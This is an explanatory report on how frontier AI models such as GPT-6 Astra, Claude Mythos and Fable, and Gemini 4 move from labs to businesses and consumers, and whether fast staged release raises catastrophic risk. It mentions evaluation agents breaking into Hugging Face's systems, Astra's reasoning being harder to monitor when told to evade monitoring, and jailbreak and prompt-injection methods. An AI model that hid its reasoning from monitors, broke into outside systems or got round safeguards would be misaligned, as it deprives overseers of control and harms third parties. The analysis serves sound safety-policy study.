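# Catastrophic risk from the fast, staged release of frontier AI models to businesses and then consumers

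## How a frontier model gets from the laboratory to a billion users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. A handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They usually follow a staged release, making a new model available to more people or with more functions at each step so that they can find problems between steps. After training, the developer uses the model for its own real work (internal deployment), then gives a limited preview to users whom it or a government has chosen. It then sells access to businesses, and finally opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms, or pays (general release). Throughout, the model usually stays on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users send it requests over the internet, which researchers call structured access.

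Each step of the release changes who the users are, what the model may do for them and how much the developer can see. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through these steps quickly. The company publicly warned about the model's hacking ability on 7 August 2026, and four weeks later subscribers paying $20 a month got access to it.

### Training and internal deployment

A model begins in training, a long computation that adjusts billions of numerical weights. Training first teaches the model to predict text well, then uses reinforcement learning to improve its scores on set tasks. GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that the run used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at the company's Stargate site in Texas. For the first time at OpenAI, other models played a significant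 part in supervising the training.

The developer's own engineers and researchers use the model first, for code, experiments and tests. The company has the weights, the logs and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), so it can see more at this stage than at any later one. It can also switch off the filters, which lets testers find out the most harmful things the model can do.

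OpenAI governs the next steps with its own *Preparedness Framework*, whose first version dates from December 2023. The *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the "Critical" level must have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

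OpenAI gave the warning of 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after tests over the preceding days, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also set monitors over every agentic use of the model, including in training, to read the chain of thought and interrupt risky activity.

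OpenAI had a recent reason to worry that testing could harm outsiders before a model's release. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither Astra nor any customer took part in the attack. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the incident and the early evidence on Astra as signs of growing risk. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back one large reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

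On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model's training data might have included some of those flaws. The company therefore assembled a set of 20 serious flaws, disclosed between June and August, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that were not yet public. In assessments by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying machine.

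In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), compared with 59% for Sol, and automatic classifiers provide further protection. OpenAI also said that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the model inside the laboratory had weaker safeguards than the public one. These are all OpenAI's measurements of its own product, and another that it published at launch is less reassuring. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors depend on reading that reasoning, although the company thinks Astra still struggles to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

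### Limited preview

In a limited preview, the developer picks its users and so knows who they are. OpenAI opened this stage for Astra on 3 September to organisations in Daybreak Access, its programme for cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) for that day described Astra as "not yet generally available", with broader access to come "over the coming days".

Developers can also release a model's abilities in stages. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, said that the version released on 3 September would review code for security flaws and help to patch them but would refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it later to defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. A model can therefore reach every paying customer while some of its abilities remain in preview. OpenAI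 meant to loosen the cyber restrictions in the weeks after the general launch.

The preview of Astra lasted about a day, but nobody outside the company could have planned on it being that short. On 1 September, OpenAI declined to give a time frame for the broad version, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). After the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that he was "hopeful" about the coming weekend. Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout* quotes his apology for a "messy rollout", written after paying subscribers complained that companies had got the model before them. OpenAI promised each paying user one extra reset of their usage limit for every day without Astra, so each further day of preview would cost the company a little.

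Safety was one reason for the staging, and hardware was another. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that a spokesperson described Astra as a very large model and pointed to computing capacity. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of any delay a company spends looking for problems and how much it spends finding enough computing capacity.

### Business access

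Some businesses get access to a model by buying accounts for their staff in a shared workspace. Others connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which takes requests from a customer's program and returns the model's answers. OpenAI priced Astra's API at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. It also announced access through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

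In a workspace, the customer's administrator controls users' access to the model. OpenAI left Astra off by default for its Enterprise customers, so an administrator had to enable it. Administrators can also restrict the model to approved websites and desktop applications and control uploads and downloads. OpenAI presents these settings as a way for a company to start with a narrow configuration and widen it later, so each company can run its own staged release within OpenAI's.

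OpenAI has less oversight of its models when customers use them through the API. Eligible customers can choose Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep the content of their requests, and this limits what it can study afterwards. OpenAI has been testing a system called Private Safety Processing that should let it monitor for danger while protecting customers' privacy. When the monitor halts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be asked to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops.

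API customers also build products for other people. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, said in a testimonial on OpenAI's launch page that it was building Astra into Devin on launch day. A preview for selected companies can therefore also reach the users of their products, whom the developer didn't select.

### Consumer release

The rollout went faster than Altman had hoped for the weekend. On 4 September, a day after the launch, Astra reached Business customers and individual Pro subscribers, and Plus subscribers got it a few hours later, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* page. By the next morning in China, Altman had announced access for all of these groups and for Enterprise users, according to *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. OpenAI had promised API access as part of the same broad rollout.

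Users' access depended on how much they paid. ChatGPT now has three main parts: Chat for conversation, Work for longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and Codex for software development.

| Plan | Access opened (2026) | Where the plan includes Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Selected Daybreak organisations | 3 September | By arrangement with OpenAI |
| Business | 4 September | Chat, Work and Codex |
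| Pro, $100 or $200 a month | 4 September | Chat (50 or 200 messages a week), Work and Codex |
| Plus, $20 a month | 4 September, some hours after Pro | Work and Codex only |
| Enterprise | By 5 September, if an administrator enables it | Chat, Work and Codex |

The launch announcement did not list a free plan. The cheapest plan with Astra offered it in Work and Codex, where a model acts on files, websites and code, but not in ordinary conversation. Consumers on that plan therefore first used Astra as an agent.

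At this stage the developer has little say over who its users are. Consumers are far more numerous than business customers, and nobody has vetted them. But the developer sees much of what they do, because OpenAI may use their conversations to improve the performance and safety of its models unless they opt out. Consumer use can therefore be more visible to the developer than the traffic of a business customer with Zero Data Retention. OpenAI also assesses accounts for risk, and Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from those rated as higher risk.

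Businesses do not always get a new model before consumers do. Altman wrote that the broad rollout would begin "as usual" with Pro subscribers, who are individuals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) show that GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September, went first to Pro users and then to Plus, Business, Enterprise and education customers. Large organisations came last, and Enterprise and education administrators again had to switch the model on.

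### How many users, and how often the model changes

ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in 2023 to about 1.2 billion, or about a seventh of the world's population, by September 2026. OpenAI can release a model to all of these users, but in Astra's first days only paying users had access, within limits. A company that releases a new model to its existing subscribers does not have to find them, and they need to install an update at most.

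The models also replace one another quickly. Astra arrived a little over a year after the first GPT-5 models. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026 and its first with Critical capability about seven months later. GPT-6.1 Sol, an improvement on GPT-6 Sol, began to reach users 26 days after Astra did, while OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A new model does not necessarily lead its competitors. In the results OpenAI published with Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 to Astra's 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, while Astra led on most of the mathematics and computer-use tests. With only weeks between models, a developer may still be learning how people use one when it releases the next.

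### What counts as a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Because the definition covers development as well as deployment, a disaster during internal testing would count.

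The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which it defines without a casualty figure. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale along the chain of products built on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. California's definition does not include reach. If a model slightly misled hundreds of millions of people and no single event did much damage, the risk could be systemic under the EU Act but would fall outside California's definition of catastrophe. If a single user killed 60 people with a nerve agent made with a model's expert help, that would meet California's threshold however few others used the model.

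Developers have to work with both legal terms and with their own definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to match the two legal regimes, notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The Californian threshold is more useful here because one can check whether an event meets it. Fifty deaths would be a terrible accident, but many people who warn of catastrophe from AI have thousands or millions in mind, and evidence that a release practice could lead to the smaller disaster does not by itself show that it could lead to the larger one.

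The claim examined here is that the present way of releasing frontier models, to selected organisations, then to businesses and the public within days, makes a catastrophe more likely. The claim has three parts. First, the time between stages, and between one model and the next, is too short for developers or anyone else to find dangerous faults and act on them. Second, release is weakly governed, because the company that gains from a launch also runs most of the tests and decides whether to launch, under rules that it wrote and can rewrite, and public authorities have limited power to stop it. Third, release exposes a model so widely that a fault too rare for testers to find gets a very large number of chances to occur, in settings that nobody tried. Each part could be true without the others, and even all three together do not support the conclusion unless some of those faults can cause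 catastrophic damage before anyone contains them. Defenders of staged release accept much of this description but argue that small, early steps reveal faults while they are still easy to fix, and that holding a model back only leads to a larger shock later.

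## Staged release: what is staged, and whether business users predict consumer use

Developers can stage a release by holding back different things at first, and what they hold back affects which problems they can find before the next stage. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which compares ways to release AI systems, describes the time between stages as a chance to watch for malicious users and research possible harms.

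A developer can release a weaker version of the model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. People's use of the weaker version shows what they will want from the stronger one, but not what the stronger one can do. Developers now more often give the full model to a few users before the rest. Some hold back functions instead. In 2022 Stability AI let people make images with its model Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before it released the weights, which let them run and alter the model themselves. A developer can also withhold fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) for the first weeks. Another option is to open the model to everyone under strict safeguards and relax them as the developer learns which refusals are unnecessary, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's cyber restrictions.

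Staged release means widening access to a single model in steps. It is easy to confuse with structured access and iterative deployment, because the same companies practise all three. Structured access concerns only how people reach a model, and a developer can keep a model under it for years without planning to widen access. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of models and applies what it learns from the use of each one to the next. Staged release usually depends on structured access, because a developer can decide who gets the model next only while it controls the weights. Stability AI lost control of its release schedule when somebody leaked the weights of Stable Diffusion 12 days after the hosted service opened.

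Developers that plan to publish a model's weights can still release the model in stages first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened access more widely through its API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this is a company's description of its own release. The framework also notes that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

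### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs of text. It had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, or weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released them over nine months, from smallest to largest. It released the version with 124 million parameters in February, the one with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Each time it published the weights, so anyone could download a version and keep it.

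OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It wanted the nine months to study each version before releasing the next, and to give researchers and the public time to get used to convincing machine-written text. A stage can therefore test the model or warn everybody else, and it may do one well and the other badly.

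OpenAI learned something about misuse from GPT-2's release by monitoring forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It saw discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to carry them out. Most of the people discussing misuse knew little about machine learning. OpenAI concluded that unskilled abusers were a less immediate threat than it had thought, but admitted that its method would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

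Four research groups also studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue the opening of a real New York Times article and showed readers the most readable results. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Results from the two larger versions scored about 75%, statistically similar to the real articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This was useful evidence for deciding whether to release the largest version, since it suggested that doing so would add little to the danger of fake news.

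Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and got text that kept to the ideology of each. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise as machine-written. OpenAI's simple detector classified 88% of samples correctly for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest. But OpenAI found that detectors trained on a small version's text did worse on a large version's, although detectors trained on the large version also worked on the small one. Defences that a developer prepares using a weaker model can therefore be inadequate for a stronger one.

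The effect of the stages on what came next is harder to judge. OpenAI published its detector and cited the lack of visible misuse and its partners' work as reasons for releasing the two largest versions. It also gave a reason that had little to do with the tests, which was that motivated people could reproduce the remaining versions because it had already described the method and released the smaller ones. Students at Brown University had already published a similar model. OpenAI said that real-world misuse would affect the timing of its decisions, but it did not say how much misuse would stop a release. People still disagree about whether the caution was useful.

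### Mythos Preview and the case for defenders first

In 2026 Anthropic staged a release by restricting who could use the model. On 7 April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a group of technology and security companies through Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared unprecedented cybersecurity risks and a greater likelihood of large AI-driven attacks that year. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

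Anthropic and Google both argue that defenders should get such models first. A model that can find software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in June that other developers would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and they may release those models without safeguards against misuse. Defenders who start early can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The argument holds only if defenders can repair flaws, and get the repairs installed, nearly as fast as the model finds them.

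Glasswing tested that premise within weeks. By 22 May, its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some large organisations kept up with the fixes. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

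Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, was patched more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. It noted that the usual period for repairs had not yet ended and that it had probably missed some patches. But it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

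In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches strange and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic has a sound reason to keep them secret. But until the patches are out, outsiders have to take the totals largely on trust, and the totals are the main evidence that the preview achieved anything.

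Anthropic opened a model of this class to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the preview began. The software industry normally allows 90 days between discovering a flaw and publishing it, so that the maker can fix it and users can update. The defenders' head start was shorter than that, and would have been much too short if the public version had kept all of the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic tried to remove that ability with safeguards. The public version, Claude Fable 5, uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to the existing partners with some safeguards lifted (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5 hands certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying models to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said that the company was being deliberately conservative and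 that some legitimate work would go to the weaker model too. Anthropic reported handovers in under 5% of sessions (Forrester, *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*). Penn expected unnecessary handovers to decline as testing continued after launch, but a US government directive interrupted public use from 12 June to 1 July (Lutkus, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, 2026).

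The preview clearly changed Glasswing. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, sectors the original group had barely covered. It also began to move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. The preview's effect on the general release is less clear. On 22 May Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop severe misuse of such models. On 2 June it still described the necessary safeguards as something it had "yet to develop", and a week later it released Fable 5.

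Perhaps Anthropic had hoped for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones that also caught harmless requests. In its June post, the company named precision as part of the difficulty, and Penn's remark is consistent with this explanation. But Anthropic had set no public standard for checking the decision. Before the release, the trade publication EM360Tech noted that the company had not explained what threshold the safeguards had to reach.

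Anthropic also could not have learned much from the partners about how well the public safeguards would work against people with bad intentions. The partners' nine weeks of defensive work showed how powerful the model was. But an outside summary of the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), also titled *Project Glasswing*, says that classifiers monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse without blocking anything. Fable 5, by contrast, relies on diverting dangerous requests before the stronger model answers them. The evidence for that approach came from Anthropic's own evaluations and from internal and external testers who tried to get round the safeguards.

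Anthropic skipped the preview for later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went to the public on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows the same split for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both dated 9 November. Partners now get a more permissive model than the public, but they don't get it earlier.

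### Gemini 4 and the two-week preview

Google also used a preview, but a shorter one. On 30 September 2026 it gave Gemini 4 Argon to members of its Fairwind Program. Google had set up the program for selected cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners, according to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* argues, as Anthropic does, that defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies need a head start. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams and forbids partners to resell or share their access.

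Google did not give a date for the next stage. Kanchwala wrote in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying API customers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan would come next. Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would begin to let them in once it was convinced that Argon was robust enough. That condition is better than a fixed date because it allows bad results to delay the release, but only Google knew what would count as robust enough.

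The defenders' preview lasted two weeks. Google then released Argon worldwide to developers, businesses and paying consumers at the same time, but not to users of the free plan, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. That article and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* give prices, benchmark results and examples of the model's work. Neither mentions a fault that the defenders found or a safeguard that Google changed because of them. The preview may well have led to both, but if a developer publishes nothing about what it found, the public can't tell whether a preview tested the model or only delayed its release.

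Google released the next model in the family, Gemini 4 Carbon, on much the same timetable. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, reports that a select group of cybersecurity defenders received it in late October, and that Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers, paying developers and businesses on 10 November. Eight days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, announced a faster and cheaper model. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon*, an Italian report, describes Neon as close to Carbon in quality, with the same protections. Subscribers to the $20 plan could use Neon, but Google limited the version for cyber work to Fairwind. Only Hydrogen, the weakest of the four models, is free, so Google stages access by model ability as well as by user.

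| Model | First stage | Time until wider release | What the wider group received |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Smallest version, for anyone | Nine months to the full version | Weights of every version |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 security partners | Nine weeks | Fable 5, which sends risky requests to a weaker model |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected Daybreak organisations | One day | Astra with restrictions on cyber work |
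| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind members | Two weeks | Argon, for businesses and paying consumers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cybersecurity defenders | About two weeks | Carbon, for businesses and the highest-paying consumers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None | None | Fable 5.2 for the public, Mythos 5.2 for partners |

### What makes a stage a real test

A trouble-free stage is good evidence about the next one only under certain conditions. The early users must resemble the later ones in both their tasks and their aims. The developer must be able to see what the early users do. The stage must last long enough for a harm to happen and for someone to notice it and trace it to the model. Finally, bad results must stop the next step under a set rule, because otherwise the developer may find a serious fault and still release on schedule.

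Developers usually choose the early users themselves, which can bias the evidence. They may pick people who use the model much as the developer expects, and those people may keep quiet about problems for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of general-purpose models, therefore proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. The developers of Mythos, Astra and Argon ran their own preview programmes and selected the partners. Many partners were also large customers or suppliers of the developer, which gave them another reason not to criticise it publicly.

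*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that no standard exists for timing, but that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. If a model crashes a common program or refuses ordinary requests, thousands of users will report it on the first day. But a criminal who uses a model to prepare an intrusion may not act for weeks, and the victim may take even longer to discover it. A one-day preview can therefore catch crashes and needless refusals, but will almost certainly miss this kind of misuse.

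Written rules for stopping a release do exist. The framework by Tse and colleagues has three risk zones. A developer may release a green model fully, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends that developers try frontier models in limited settings before they consider full deployment, and adapt their plans to what they learn. It described this practice as an "emerging and less-explored guardrail" and its effectiveness as still uncertain.

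GPT-2's staged release allowed ample time, and its early users resembled its later ones because every version was public. However, OpenAI could see little of what people did with the model, because they ran it on their own computers. Anthropic could closely monitor the partners using Mythos Preview, but they were security professionals at organisations it had approved, and they could not be expected to behave like the public. Google's first stage for Argon had similar users and lasted less than a quarter as long as Mythos Preview's.

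### From business users to consumers

In 2026, businesses rarely had time to try out a new model before consumers got it, although companies often describe a release as moving from businesses to consumers. Google gave Argon and Carbon to ordinary businesses and paying consumers at the same time. Anthropic put Fable 5 on its individual and business plans together. OpenAI's subscribers got Astra within a day of the first companies, and individuals got GPT-6.1 Sol before businesses did. Only vetted security partners had a separate stage, and most businesses do not resemble them.

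Even if a developer gave only businesses access to a model for a month, an absence of incidents would be weak evidence about deliberate misuse by the public, because business users have stronger reasons to behave. A business customer has a name, an address, a contract and usually an administrator. Keverenge reports that consumers, by contrast, must be at least 18 and have a paid subscription and a personal account to use Carbon in Google's search engine. Somebody planning a crime is unlikely to use an account that their employer manages, and a person who loses a private account can often open another.

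Business use can be unsafe even under contract. An employee can misuse an account, a criminal can steal its password, and a company that builds the model into its own product gives strangers access to it. If the developer can see this traffic, it could observe hostile use before the consumer release.

A developer often cannot review how businesses use its models, because many have negotiated zero data retention. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, and on 9 June it began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses whose earlier agreements, as Forrester noted, had promised zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one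 will get through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be detected only by running a classifier across many requests.

Business customers objected, especially those with legal duties of confidentiality. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the policy an unforced error, since OpenAI and other rivals still offered zero retention. Anthropic relented when it released Fable 5.1, announcing a system that would keep the monitoring data on cloud servers under the customer's control. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. Anthropic now extends the same temporary option to Fable 5.2 for customers' internal applications. Its classifiers still check each request as it arrives,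 but for these customers Anthropic does not keep the record that it had called necessary for catching the slower attacks.

Businesses and consumers also use models for different things. Google promotes Argon for coding, finance, legal work and science. Researchers who studied the use of ChatGPT in 2025 found that most messages had nothing to do with work. People ask chatbots about their health, their quarrels and their children's homework, often alone and sometimes in distress. A developer could watch banks and software companies use a model for a year and learn almost nothing about how it answers a frightened patient or a teenager who has come to depend on it. Few such conversations could lead to a catastrophe by themselves, but they show that a clean record with businesses is a poor guide to how a model will respond to consumers, including when they ask about poisons or explosives.

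Business use is a better guide than consumer use to some failures, especially those of agents. A company may connect a model to its code, email and customer records, where the model can delete, overwrite or disclose things that a chatbot never touches. It may also let the agent read documents from outsiders, who can hide instructions in them to hijack the agent (prompt injection). Large companies have the staff and records to notice such failures, while a consumer whose agent has deleted a folder may not notice for months. Google said that Argon increased code submissions by agents inside the company by more than 35% and cut rollbacks, in which engineers undo a faulty change, by nearly a third, as Digital Trends reports. This is Google's account of its own model, but it shows that a company with good records can count an agent's mistakes.

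Some of the evidence from business use applies to consumers. Subscribers to the cheapest ChatGPT plan with Astra could use it only as an agent, so they were exposed to many of the faults that businesses could have found first. But they had no administrator to restrict which websites the agent visited, and no security team to notice odd behaviour. They could also lose the only copy of a file through a failure that would set a company back by an afternoon.

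A developer could learn how consumers will use a model by giving the finished version, with the public safeguards switched on, to a small random sample of subscribers, keeping records of how they use it, and waiting several weeks before releasing it to the rest. The sample would contain few dangerous people, so it would miss the rarest kinds of misuse, but it would predict consumer use far better than a preview with banks, however many took part. The previews of Mythos, Astra and Argon included no such sample.

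### Small steps and large ones

Staging a release may be unnecessary when the new model is only slightly better than those already on sale, because a preview would uncover little new danger. It would also be almost unnecessary for a developer that tested its models thoroughly before release, built safeguards that resisted jailbreaks and monitored use closely. These objections seem right for many releases. But staging becomes more important when a modest gain in capability would make catastrophic misuse possible, and when developers are still poor at testing or at preventing misuse.

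In cybersecurity, the models of 2026 appear to meet both exceptions. Anthropic called Mythos "a step change" in AI performance, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Axios reports that in another test, the model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a published flaw in the core of Windows. Schneier disputes that Mythos stood out from its rivals, and he may be right about finding flaws, which other models also do well. But OpenAI's test on recent browser flaws also showed a large jump in exploit writing from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

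The safeguards were also too weak to make staging unnecessary. In May Anthropic judged that no developer had adequate safeguards, and in September Astra still failed to refuse some of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. These facts make a strong case for staging the release of a model with new hacking abilities, but a weaker one for the stages that developers chose. The useful length of a warning period depends on how quickly people can repair software. Anthropic found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which is about as long as Argon's defenders had to use the model.

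Updates such as Fable 5.1 look more like the small steps for which a preview adds little. But Tse and colleagues warn that slight increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable by itself, and they advise developers to review the trend as well as the latest model. If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor, its models could go from harmless to dangerous without any single step being large enough to justify a preview.

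## Exposure: how rare failures add up across billions of uses

When a developer opens a model to the public after a preview, more people use it, and for more kinds of things. Exposure includes both volume, the number of times people use the model, and variety, the number of different settings in which they use it. A company that sorts invoices with a model may send it ten million requests a month that are nearly all alike. A hundred people trying the model at home over a weekend may send only a few thousand, on anything from tax to divorce.

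Heavier use gives a model more chances to fail in ways too rare to appear in a small trial, while more varied use exposes it to settings the trial left out, where it may fail often. Running a trial for longer increases the volume of use but adds little variety if the users stay the same.

### The number of uses

Let p be the failure rate, the share of uses in which the model does a specified harmful thing, and suppose that the outcome of one use has no influence on any other. A single use then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is therefore

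1 − (1 − p)^n

and the average number of failures is np. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this product to turn a failure rate from tests into the number of failures to expect at a given volume.

Suppose a model fails once in 100 million uses.

| Number of uses | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
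| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

Out of a hundred trials of a million uses each, about 99 would show no failures, but a billion uses would almost certainly include at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people and programs query language models billions of times a day, so a popular model could reach the number of uses in the table's last row within days.

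Real uses are not fully independent. People share prompts that worked, an attacker repeats the same request, and a faulty update affects everyone at once. For the same average failure rate, this clustering makes a trial more likely to have no failures, but when failures do occur, there tend to be many. A trial with no failures is therefore weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it would be if uses were independent.

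The count also depends on what a tester calls a failure. In the stress tests just mentioned, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS gave gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Google's Gemma gave almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. A tester who counts gibberish as a failure will get a different failure rate p, and so a different total for the same number of uses n. Most failures do little damage, so ten failures in a billion uses could mean ten rude replies or, much less probably, ten people getting working help with an attack.

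### What a clean trial can rule out

A developer does not know p. After a trial without failures, it can only ask how high p might still be, and statisticians have a quick answer called the rule of three. Find the failure rate at which a clean trial would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

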